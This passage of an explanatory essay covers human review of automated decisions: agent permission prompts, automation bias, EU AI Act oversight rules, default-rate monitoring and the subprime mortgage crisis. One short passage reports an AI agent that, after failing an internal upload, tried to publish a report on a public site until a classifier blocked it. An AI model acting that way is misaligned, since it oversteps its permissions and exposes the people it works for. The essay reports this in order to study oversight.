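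People object more often when they have a larger decision to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be reading plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and nobody has tested whether they would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic has also found that experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users do, yet interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

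These findings suggest asking people to approve the plan, settle cases that the automatic check can't, and step in when they see the work going wrong. Claude Code already goes back to asking the user if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But stepping in comes too late when an agent has done something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

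### Reviewers who intervene and reviewers who decide

The testers intervened too rarely, but a reviewer who intervenes often can still miss the worst errors. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants started each prediction with a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, which 184 of them could adjust and the other 108 had to accept.

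People who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they weren't approving them automatically. But they adjusted 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors and 64% of the rest, and their adjustments to the worst ones were smaller. Their final predictions missed the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when nobody could adjust.

The set-up helps explain why these differences are small. Sele and Chugunova's participants saw the same facts about each student as the model had used and never learned how accurate their predictions were, so they had little basis for telling which recommendations were badly wrong. They probably needed better information. More attention would have helped the coding testers, who could have recognised a dangerous command by reading it. An organisation should find out whether its reviewers lack information or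 attention before it tries to fix the review.

Some reviewers hardly respond to the algorithm. In the field experiment reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a selective US university gave each of 19,545 applicants two scores from 1 to 10, using two models of similar accuracy, and showed admissions officers one of the two at random. Among the 73% of applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error includes an effect of about one percentage point, which would matter at a university that admits only 5.4% of applicants.

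The experiment can't distinguish whether the officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. It also doesn't show that they were catching the models' mistakes. But the university used the score only to direct their attention. The officers read the essays and recommendation letters and made their own decisions, so they never had a ready-made decision to approve.

In Catalonia, software called RisCanvi rates each inmate's risk of reoffending, and a prison official confirms or changes the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials disagreed with the software only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Such frequent agreement suggests that the officials add little, though a high-risk rating can be reasonable even if most inmates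 who receive it don't reoffend.

German consumer lenders combine the two arrangements. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The lenders' software recommends approving or refusing the clear cases. As at the invented lender, unclear cases go to a person, a risk analyst who considers further criteria and decides largely independently.

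Staff can also bypass the software when its form has no place for the relevant facts. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The severance easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as an applicant with no income.

The study can't show that the analysts' decisions were good, because it has no data on how the loans turned out and many of the experts thought highly of human judgment. It is more useful for understanding what may stop a reviewer from disagreeing. Fear of blame is one possibility, as it was for the bail judges. Some interviewees also overestimated the software, and staff called it AI although it was a set of simple rules.

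### Legal duties of human oversight

Many laws require a human reviewer. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. A government adopts an algorithm because the algorithm predicts better than its staff, then asks the staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

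Green's more serious charge is that requiring a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its failures onto the reviewer. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective. But the chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the software's vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose to deploy such a system.

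Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence. If it does change sentences, the court should have examined whether it was good enough for that use, and the judge's discretion doesn't replace that examination.

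Human reviewers are worth requiring because they sometimes correct an algorithm's mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a study of the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which found that staff narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation. The gap would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% with the staff's decisions. The man with the severance pay would probably not have got a loan if nobody had been able to bypass the software. A reviewer also gives people someone to appeal to, and requiring one forces developers to build in ways to overrule the system.

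Oversight can also make people more willing to use an algorithm. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose the model over another person in 66% of cases when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. This helps only if the algorithm is better than the alternative.

These are good reasons to have a reviewer, but they don't answer Green's objection to treating the reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works, and then win public approval, before using the algorithm for high-stakes decisions. A legal duty could include much of this by requiring organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

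European law already gives some protection against reviewers who only click "approve". Züger and colleagues describe a European Court of Justice ruling on Schufa, a German credit bureau. The court held that a decision still counts as solely automated if the person who makes it "draws strongly" on the software's output, so a lender can't avoid the restrictions on automated decisions just by adding a person.

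The EU's AI Act goes further for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Reviewers must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system, according to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Human Oversight*.

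Article 14 doesn't say what share of errors reviewers must catch. Since automation bias persists after training, a company could make its reviewers fully aware of it and they could still miss most errors. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the trade body Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

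### Designing the review

The hypothetical lender should start by having the underwriter review fewer files. Reviewing all 1,000 files at $50 each costs $50,000 but reduces the cost of wrong decisions by only $43,000, even if the underwriter stays alert throughout. Suppose the software can pick out 100 files that contain 4 of the 5 mistakes. Reviewing these costs $5,000. If the underwriter catches 3 of the mistakes and wrongly refuses one good applicant, the lender saves $30,500 overall. The underwriter also encounters a mistake every 25 files on average, instead of every 200.

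The evidence that a shorter queue improves attention is indirect and comes mainly from the coding testers, who blocked fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. Even early in a session, they missed about 83% of dangerous commands, so cutting the number of prompts won't be enough by itself.

Reviewing plans is another way to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. At the lender, a plan would be a proposed change to a cut-off, or an overlay for everyone in a town. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is encouraging, but a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous step. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect this, but the classifier blocked the attempt. An organisation that reviews plans therefore still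 needs an automatic check on the steps.

Explaining each output to the reviewer is popular but has less support. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong.

The lender can plant errors to find out whether its underwriters are reading the files. It would add invented applications containing known mistakes to the queue and cancel any that the underwriters approved, so no real applicant would be affected. If it planted 40 and the underwriters caught 20, it could estimate their catch rate at 50%, give or take about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's altered prompt shows that a planted error can reveal inattention that can't be seen in an approval rate. It doesn't show that planted errors keep people alert, because each tester saw only one.

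Underwriters could also record their judgment before they see the software's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating for each case, supposedly from an AI, and one of these ratings was wrong. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

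The advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating. Only 43% of them gave the right final answer, not significantly more than the 34% among those who had seen the AI's rating from the start. Across both groups, only 25 people accepted the wrong rating, but 67 chose "medium", much like the people who split the difference between their own forecast and an algorithm's. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again helped only until people saw the AI's answer.

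The lender should therefore keep the underwriter's first judgment on file and not let the underwriter quietly replace it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person or a committee should settle disagreements between the reviewer and the AI, so a second underwriter could decide any file where the two disagree. Because underwriters must read the whole file to make a first judgment, the lender could require one only for the files its software refers and a small random sample of the rest. The sample would also give underwriters practice in deciding without the software, a skill they can otherwise lose.

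## Noticing that conditions have changed

An underwriter can read every file carefully and still miss a change that affects all of them, such as the regime shock described earlier. To notice this kind of change, the lender has to compare whole groups of recent applications and loans with previous groups. The right comparison depends on what has changed.

### How a procedure stops fitting the world

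The simplest change is in the mix of applicants. Suppose a lender normally makes 4,000 loans a month to borrowers scoring 750 or above, of whom 1% default, and 2,000 to borrowers scoring 700–749, of whom 2% default, so it expects 80 defaults. If a competitor wins over many of the safest customers, and the lender now makes 2,000 loans to the first group and 4,000 to the second, it should expect 100. Defaults rise by a quarter, but the score is as accurate as before and the cut-offs are still right. The lender can see this shift in the applications as they arrive. The shift becomes dangerous when the new applicants are unlike any the lender has dealt with, such as delivery drivers whose income changes every week, because the lender has no past loans to check the score against.

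A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as a regime shock, is harder to see. The lender can check its inputs every day and find nothing wrong, because the change shows up only in the loans' outcomes.

People may also change their behaviour because the procedure, or a policy around it, has changed. Suppose the score adds 30 points for a deposit of at least 10%, because borrowers who had saved that much usually repaid. Of every 1,000 applicants, 400 have such a deposit and 1% of them would default, compared with 3% of the other 600. Dealers work out the rule. For 200 of those 600 applicants, they raise the price of the car and record the difference as a deposit. Now 600 of the 1,000 appear to have a deposit, and about 1.7% of them would default. The lender can see the share with a deposit rise from 40% to 60%, but this looks like an improvement in the applicants. It needs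 repayment data to find out that a deposit no longer predicts repayment as well as it did.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was attacking the way economists tested government policies on statistical models of the economy. The models had the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is the policy, *ε* is chance, and *θ* is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as how much of an extra dollar people spend. To compare two policies, economists changed *x* and left *θ* alone. Lucas objected that *θ* describes people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and that their expectations depend on the policy. A new policy therefore changes *θ*. A comparison that uses the old *θ* is invalid, however well the model fitted the past.

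One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by treating it as a permanent price cut. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, so firms expect them to end and hurry to buy before the price goes back up. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted. More realistic delays in investment would probably make the ratio somewhat smaller.

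Lucas thought the critique mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, because forecasters were already correcting their models as they went along. If recent predictions had been too high, they lowered the next one by the average error, much as a lender applies an overlay. This works while behaviour drifts slowly, but it doesn't show how people will respond to a new rule. The lender can keep correcting its score while a few dealers learn to inflate deposits, but it can't use its past loans to predict what would happen if it published the scoring formula.

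### Signals, from fastest to slowest

A lender can learn of a change in conditions before it shows up in loan applications. The application form has no field for news that a plant will close in March or that the government is letting borrowers postpone payments, so someone at the lender has to ask whether such an event makes past loans a bad guide to new ones.

When news breaks, people can misjudge even the direction of its effect. *Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerdá, 2026) describes how US banks fared when unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.7% in a single month in 2020. Banks that had adopted CECL, an accounting rule that makes them set money aside for all the losses they expect over a loan's life, increased these reserves sharply. The share of loans that banks wrote off then fell from what was already a record low, largely because of government help to households. The news was a good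 reason to watch the loans closely, but a lender that responded by refusing more applicants would have turned away many who were going to repay.

Unusual inputs appear within days or weeks. Normally, 60% of the invented lender's 10,000 monthly applicants score 700 or above. Chance alone would rarely move that share by more than one percentage point, so a month at 63% almost certainly reflects a real change. The change may be harmless, for instance if a large dealer in a wealthy suburb has started sending applications. An input check this sensitive will produce many alarms unrelated to the score's accuracy.

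The lender should check economic conditions in the same way. Canals-Cerdá found that unemployment in US states was mostly between 3% and 7% from 2001 to 2007, and mostly between 6% and 12% from 2009 to 2011. In April 2020 it reached 28.5% in Nevada. A bank that had fitted its model to data from 2001 to 2007 could have seen in 2009, before counting any defaults, that it was using the model outside the range of that data.

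A cluster of overrides takes a few weeks to build up, but it can reveal facts that the procedure's inputs don't capture. Suppose underwriters normally cite reduced working hours in three overrides a month. If they cite it in ten, chance alone would produce a month like that only about once in 75 years. The lender's override clause calls for a review once underwriters have cited the same reason in 20 overrides, which is too high a limit for a reason this rare. A cluster can also come from the underwriters. If one of them mentions reduced hours at a meeting, the others may start looking for it, just as some bail judges became stricter after hearing about a violent crime. The head of credit should check whether the affected applicants work for the same few employers before concluding that borrowers' circumstances have changed.

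Early outcomes, such as a missed first payment, are the first direct evidence of whether the procedure still works, but they take months to appear. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance advises banks to compare their models' outputs with real outcomes, but doesn't say how often. American Banker's *The Challenge of Keeping Models Up-to-Date*, written when subprime mortgages were already failing, advised lenders to make this comparison at least monthly and to look separately at important risk segments and at each vintage, meaning the loans made in the same period. Many of the lenders' models came from years of rapidly rising house prices.

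### A running total of early defaults

Suppose the lender counts an early default whenever a borrower misses any of the first three payments. Each month it makes 1,000 loans to borrowers scoring 700–749 and expects 20 of them to default early. It fears a rise to 30 because it believes about 5% of the loans would then eventually default, above its break-even rate of 4%.

One month's count isn't enough to tell whether the rate has changed. If the true rate is still 20 a month, chance alone will produce a count of 26 or more about one month in nine. If the rate has risen to 30, the count will still be 25 or fewer about one month in five.

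In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a method for adding up weak evidence of this kind, now called the cumulative-sum test. The lender starts with a total of zero. Each month, it adds the number of early defaults minus 25, and if the result is negative, it resets the total to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + observed − 25)

It raises an alarm when the total goes above 20.

| Month | Early defaults | Observed − 25 | Running total |
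|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | +6 | 6 |
| 3 | 29 | +4 | 10 |
| 4 | 33 | +8 | 18 |
| 5 | 32 | +7 | 25 (alarm) |

A common rule is to react to a single month only when its count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 34 or more. None of these months reached that count, so the rule would have raised no alarm.

The lender subtracts 25 because it is halfway between the 20 a month it expects and the rate of 30 it fears. The total tends to fall by 5 a month if the true rate is 20 and rise by 5 if it is 30. Probability theory gives nearly the same number. A count of *x* is about 1.5ˣ × *e*⁻¹⁰ times as likely if the true rate is 30 as if it is 20. This ratio equals one when *x* is about 24.7, so any count of 25 or more is evidence for the higher rate.

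Resetting negative totals to zero stops good months from offsetting later bad ones. Without the reset, a year with 20 early defaults a month would bring the total down to −60. If defaults then rose to 30 a month, the total would take 17 months instead of five to pass 20.

The test also responds differently to one bad month than to a lasting change. If a snowstorm closes businesses and the lender counts 45 early defaults that month, the total rises from 0 to 20, just short of an alarm. If defaults then return to 20 a month, the total falls back to zero within four months.

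The choice of threshold trades delay against false alarms. The table shows approximate averages for three thresholds. The third column assumes that the count varies around 20 only by chance. The last column assumes that some months are also worse than others for ordinary reasons, such as Christmas spending, which raises the count's standard deviation from 4.4 to 7.

| Alarm when total exceeds | Monthly counts needed to detect a rise to 30 | Time between false alarms, chance only | Time between false alarms, more variable months |
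|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 3 | 50 years | 3 years |
| 20 | 5 | 4,000 years | 28 years |

A threshold of 20 would be far too cautious if only chance were at work, but it looks more reasonable once the lender allows for ordinary variation. False alarms will be more frequent still if bad months tend to follow one another, as they do in real economies. The lender should therefore try the test on several years of its own counts before choosing a threshold.

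The lender has to wait three months for the first three payments, and with a threshold of 20 it then needs about five monthly counts, so the alarm comes about eight months after the shock. By then the lender has made 8,000 of these loans. At a 5% default rate, it loses an average of $125 on each, or $1 million in total. A threshold of 10 would trigger the alarm two months earlier and save $250,000. If a shock like this comes once a decade, the lower threshold is worthwhile as long as a needless review costs less than about $80,000.

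If the mix of borrowers changes, the lender should replace the expected 20 defaults with the number the score predicts for that month's loans, and adjust the 25 to match. An alarm then indicates a fault in the score rather than riskier customers. The lender can also detect a fall in defaults to 10 by keeping a second total that adds 15 minus the observed number each month. In 2020, a lender that tested only for rises would have had no warning that it was refusing good borrowers.

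Separate totals for different groups can give an earlier warning. Canals-Cerdá found that in the early stages of the Great Recession, defaults seemed to rise faster among the riskiest car-loan borrowers than among the rest. During the pandemic, the models' errors were proportionally largest for the safest borrowers. But more totals mean more false alarms. With ten groups of 1,000 loans and a threshold of 10, the lender could expect about three false alarms a year. An alarm is only a reason to investigate, and the lender still has to decide whether to halt.

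### Shocks with no precedent

The calculation that favoured a threshold of 10 assumed that a shock comes once a decade and raises early defaults to 30. The lender has no good evidence for either figure. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them, and uncertainty, where they can't. The 2% default rate is a risk, because the lender can estimate it from thousands of past loans. In March 2020, lenders faced uncertainty, because none had data on how borrowers repay when governments close most businesses and send money to the people who worked there. The cumulative-sum test can still detect such a shock once borrowers start missing payments, but nobody can calculate the best threshold in advance.

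After the 2008 financial crisis, two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012), argued in *The dog and the frisbee* for responding to a complicated world with simpler rules rather than a more detailed model. They point out that a dog catches a frisbee without any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. They accept that a detailed rule works best when the probabilities are known. Under uncertainty, they favour simple rules because every extra number in a model has to be estimated from past data and is unreliable when the data are few, as with Dawes's fitted weights.

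In one study, investors who divided their money equally among all available assets did better than those who followed the mathematically optimal method. The optimal method needed more than 250 years of data to do better than equal division. A large bank's models for calculating its required capital could contain thousands or even millions of estimated numbers, often based on 20 to 30 years of data or less.

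Haldane and Madouros also tested two measures of a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets and counts every asset equally. The risk-weighted ratio counts risky assets more heavily, often using the bank's own models. Among about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 failed or needed government help during the crisis. Before the crisis, the leverage ratios of these 37 were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different.

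The result was reversed among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks' risks may be easier to model. They also suggest that existing US limits on leverage may have pushed banks with little room to borrow into riskier assets.

This second explanation resembles the main objection to their argument. In *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, De Gregorio (2012) argues that leverage predicted failure among the large banks because regulators hadn't limited it. Banks manage whatever regulators measure, so the regulated figure becomes less informative and the risk shows up elsewhere. If regulators had limited leverage instead, the risk-weighted ratio might have been the better predictor. This is the Lucas critique again, and it applies to simple rules as much as to complex ones.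 The small US banks fit De Gregorio's account only partly, because regulators limited their risk-weighted ratios too, and those still predicted failure.

Haldane and Madouros concede that banks could respond to a leverage limit by buying riskier assets, and they recommend giving the two ratios equal weight. This seems right, since it is harder for a bank to take more risk while satisfying both limits. The lender could likewise track some figures that affect neither its score nor its underwriters' pay, such as how often borrowers call to ask for a later payment date.

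De Gregorio's other objection is that people and dogs learn good rules of thumb through practice. A dog may chase a frisbee hundreds of times, but large financial crises come once or twice a century, so regulators have little chance to discover which simple rule works. Later evidence supports a modest version of the case for simplicity. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) finds that simple methods can "sometimes" outperform complex ones for calculating how much capital banks need.

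### What forecasters learned from two shocks

Canals-Cerdá tested how well models of loan defaults would have performed during the Great Recession and the pandemic, using car loans that US banks and credit unions had made since 2001. The models divide borrowers into eight groups by credit score and loan size, then predict each group's defaults over nine quarters from the unemployment rate and its recent change. Canals-Cerdá gave the models the actual unemployment rates, so bad economic forecasts can't explain their errors.

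A model fitted to loans from 2001 to 2005 worked well in good years but predicted far too few defaults in the Great Recession. Adding loans from 2006 and 2007 made its predictions much better. But fitting the model takes nine quarters of payments on each loan, so nobody could have fitted the improved version until early 2010, after the recession had ended.

In the pandemic, the error went the other way. A model fitted to loans from 2001 to 2017 predicted a dramatic rise in defaults that didn't happen, because government help had weakened the link between unemployment and missed payments. When Canals-Cerdá removed unemployment from the model, its predictions were much closer to what happened and almost matched those of a model refitted with loans from the pandemic.

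A second test, on credit cards, gave more mixed support for simpler models. A model that used only recent missed payments and losses did much better during the pandemic than one that also used unemployment. In the Great Recession, the model that included unemployment adjusted more quickly to the worsening economy, and it also fitted somewhat better in normal times. A lender that had permanently dropped unemployment from its model after the pandemic would be less prepared for an ordinary recession.

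Human judgment can help choose between the models. Canals-Cerdá argues that when a model omits something important, the inputs most closely correlated with the missing factor will distort its predictions most. In 2020, the missing factor was government help, which grew as unemployment rose. Someone who knew about the payments to households could have guessed that unemployment had become a misleading input, though not how misleading. Many banks recognised that the help was reducing missed payments, but often didn't fully count its benefits because they feared it was only delaying losses.

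Canals-Cerdá recommends running several models and comparing them, especially in a crisis. The lender should build the simpler model in advance, because a new one takes time to check. According to a report Canals-Cerdá cites, validating a US bank's most important models takes 12 weeks on average, and the staff who do it are under most strain during a crisis. A lender that runs both models every month can see their forecasts diverge before any borrower misses a payment. Someone can then ask whether unemployment still affects borrowers as it did when the lender made its past loans.

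## What happened in the subprime mortgage crisis

The subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 began with subprime loans, which in this case were home loans to Americans with poor credit records. Lenders sold many of these loans to banks, which pooled thousands at a time and sold investors securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid. This process is called securitization. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines securitized subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006. An earlier version of the study (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) reports that the borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 636 over those years. The scores alone would have misled anyone judging the borrowers' risk, because 33% of the loans made in 2006 defaulted within two years, compared with 16% of those made in 2001.

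### The procedures in use

US lenders made an average of 7.6 million home loans a year in the 1990s. Lending then grew quickly to a peak in 2003 and stayed high into 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Preliminary Staff Report* (2010). In 2004, Washington Mutual, which later became the largest US savings bank to fail, began to pursue higher profits through high-risk loans, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Lenders, rating agencies and banks handled all these loans with four kinds of fixed procedure.

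| Procedure | What it used | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | The borrower's record with past debts | People with a given score are as risky as they used to be |
| Automated underwriting | The score, and the loan as a share of the house's value | The valuation is honest, and a borrower in trouble can sell or refinance |
| Rating-agency model | Similar figures for every loan in a pool | House prices will not fall everywhere at once |
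| Bank's risk measure | Recent market prices | Prices will move about as much as they did recently |

A credit score doesn't include income or assets. Its designers meant it to predict repayment trouble over the next two years, and Rajan and colleagues cite a finding that it predicts mortgage defaults about 25% less well over three to five years. The underwriting software added the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the house's value. While prices were rising, borrowers who couldn't pay could usually sell the house, so even carelessly made loans did little damage.

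Banks divided each pool of loans into slices and paid the holders of the top slice first, so the lowest slices took the first losses. Because the lower-rated slices were hard to sell, banks pooled slices from many securities into a new security, a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and sliced it again. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, rating agencies gave about 80% of these CDO slices their top rating, triple-A. The agencies believed that if one of the underlying securities went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

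Suppose a CDO holds ten such securities, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if at least four of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,000. If a nationwide fall in house prices would make all ten fail together, the chance of a loss is 1 in 20.

Banks measured the risk of their own holdings mainly by value at risk, an estimate of the loss they should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. They usually based this estimate on recent price movements. The prices of top-rated mortgage securities had hardly moved, so the estimates were small. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a $40 billion position in such securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

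### How securitization undermined the models

Rajan and colleagues argue that securitization removed lenders' reason to gather soft information, such as whether a borrower's job was secure. Suppose the invented car lender has 100 applicants with similar scores, 8 of whom would default. An underwriter who phones all 100, at $50 a call, can identify 5 of the 8. The calls cost $5,000 and, if the lender keeps its loans, save it $60,000 in losses.

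Now suppose the lender sells every loan to investors at a profit of $300. The investors can see an applicant's score but can't tell whether anyone phoned, so they pay the same price either way. The calls still cost the lender $5,000, and it loses another $1,500 in profit by refusing five applicants, so it is better off not phoning. If it has to keep some of the loans and can't choose which, the calls are worthwhile only if it sells less than about 89% of the loans.

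If the lender makes the calls, 3 of its 95 loans will default, or about 3%, compared with 8 of 100 if it doesn't. A model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 3% for these scores, and nothing in the applicants' recorded data shows that the rate is now 8%. This is the Lucas critique applied to lenders, since the model's estimates depended on how lenders had been choosing borrowers.

The share of subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. If lenders were gathering less soft information, their interest rates should have depended more on the recorded facts. The credit score and loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000 and 50% in 2006. Lenders also charged people with the same score increasingly similar rates, especially people with scores below about 580, for whom soft information matters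 most.

Securitization also made it cheaper for lenders to raise money. If this had led them to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, they would have charged those borrowers more, and interest rates would have varied more among borrowers with the same credit score.

Rajan and colleagues next fitted a standard model to about 268,000 loans made from 1997 to 2000. It predicted default within 24 months from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and whether the borrower had fully documented their income and assets. They then applied the model unchanged to later loans.

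| Year of loan | Defaults the model predicted | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

The predictions fell partly because credit scores rose. The general fall in interest rates after 2000 probably also contributed, because the model treated a low rate as a sign of a safe borrower.

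The model underpredicted most for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among loans made in 2006, a score 70 points lower added about 8 percentage points to the error. When the researchers fitted separate models and updated them every year, the errors for 2006 loans averaged 20.1 points for borrowers with little documentation and 9.8 points for those with full documentation. The two groups lived in largely the same areas, so differences in local house prices are unlikely to explain the gap.

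As a check, the researchers used poorly documented loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999, before securitization had grown much. The average error was less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

House prices explain part of the failure. Even with yearly updates, the model's error was 8.3 points for all 2005 loans and 15.1 points for those from 2006. Giving the model the actual change in house prices over the next two years, which nobody knew at the time, reduced these errors to 4.9 and 6.1 points. The same information made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising.

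Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, question whether securitization was the main reason default models failed. They tested these models on millions of mortgages of all kinds made from 2004 to 2016. The models could be very inaccurate even for loans made after 2008, when the private securitization market had collapsed, and machine learning didn't solve the problem. Kiefer and Mayock suggest that the link between what a lender knows when making a loan and what later happens to the borrower, such as a fall in the value of their house, keeps changing.

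This result shows that default models can fail even when lenders' incentives don't change, but it doesn't explain why the errors before the crisis were so much larger for poorly documented borrowers. Securitization probably made a fragile kind of model worse, especially in cases where talking to the borrower would have helped most.

### The loans that reviewers failed and banks bought anyway

Before buying a pool of loans, a bank would usually hire a firm to check a sample of the files against the lender's guidelines and the bank's own limits. The largest such firm was Clayton Holdings. Its reviewers failed a loan if it broke the guidelines and had no strength to make up for it, such as a large deposit. The bank could then override the reviewer's grade by waiving the failure.

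HuffPost reported the results Clayton gave the commission for January 2006 to June 2007. Of 911,039 loans, 28% failed, and banks waived 39% of those failures, or 100,653 loans. HousingWire reports that 54% met the standards, so the remaining 18% must have passed because of an offsetting strength.

These figures don't show that all the failed loans were bad. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010), a statement by a Clayton executive, explains that some broke a guideline only slightly, such as a score of 640 where the lender required 650. Others had a valuation the evidence didn't support, or an income that was implausible for the borrower's job. A bank with strict limits would also have more failures, and Clayton thought this was true of Deutsche Bank. But the waivers were common enough to need an explanation. Banks waived 11% of all the loans Clayton reviewed, while the invented lender's override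 clause calls for a review at 2%.

The unreviewed loans were a bigger problem. Clayton typically reviewed about 10% of the loans in a pool, and as little as 5% near the end of the boom. Suppose a bank has 100 loans checked at random from a pool of 1,000, and 28 fail. It waives 11 and removes the other 17. The 900 unchecked loans probably contain another 252 that would fail, so 263 of the 983 loans the bank buys are defective. The review has reduced the share of defective loans from 28% to 27%.

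A bank that took the sample seriously would have checked more of the pool. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, told the commission he had heard that some firms had a "three strikes" practice instead. If a sample turned up bad loans, the seller could have another 5% to 10% of the pool checked, and a loan had to turn up in repeated samples before anyone excluded it for good. With samples that small, few loans would be drawn often enough to be excluded.

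Beal testified that clients used Clayton's reports to negotiate lower prices. A bank could therefore accept a loan that had failed Clayton's review, pay less for it and pass the risk on to investors, who, as far as Clayton knew, never saw the reports. The bank knew about the loan's problems when it overrode the review, but the investors who stood to lose money had no say in the decision.

Rating agencies could have used the same reports. Johnson testified that Clayton offered its data to Standard & Poor's in 2006 and to Moody's and Fitch in 2007. All three liked the idea but declined. Johnson said they declined because an agency with this information would have had to be stricter, and banks would have taken their business to a more lenient one. This is one executive's account of other firms' motives, but it fits how the agencies earned their money. The banks that created the securities paid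 for the ratings, and more securities meant more fees.

Rajan and colleagues found further evidence that the ratings did not reflect the problem. They looked at how much loss the lower slices of each pool could absorb before the triple-A slice lost anything. Pools whose loans were riskier than the model predicted should have had more of that protection, but the relationship was weak at best. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the market had collapsed.

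The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that financial firms had let models replace judgment "in too many instances", and that people, not "computer models gone haywire", had caused the crisis. Clayton's figures support both conclusions. Investors relied on ratings without looking at the loans, and banks that had looked at them used their discretion to keep buying.

### Goldman Sachs and BNP Paribas

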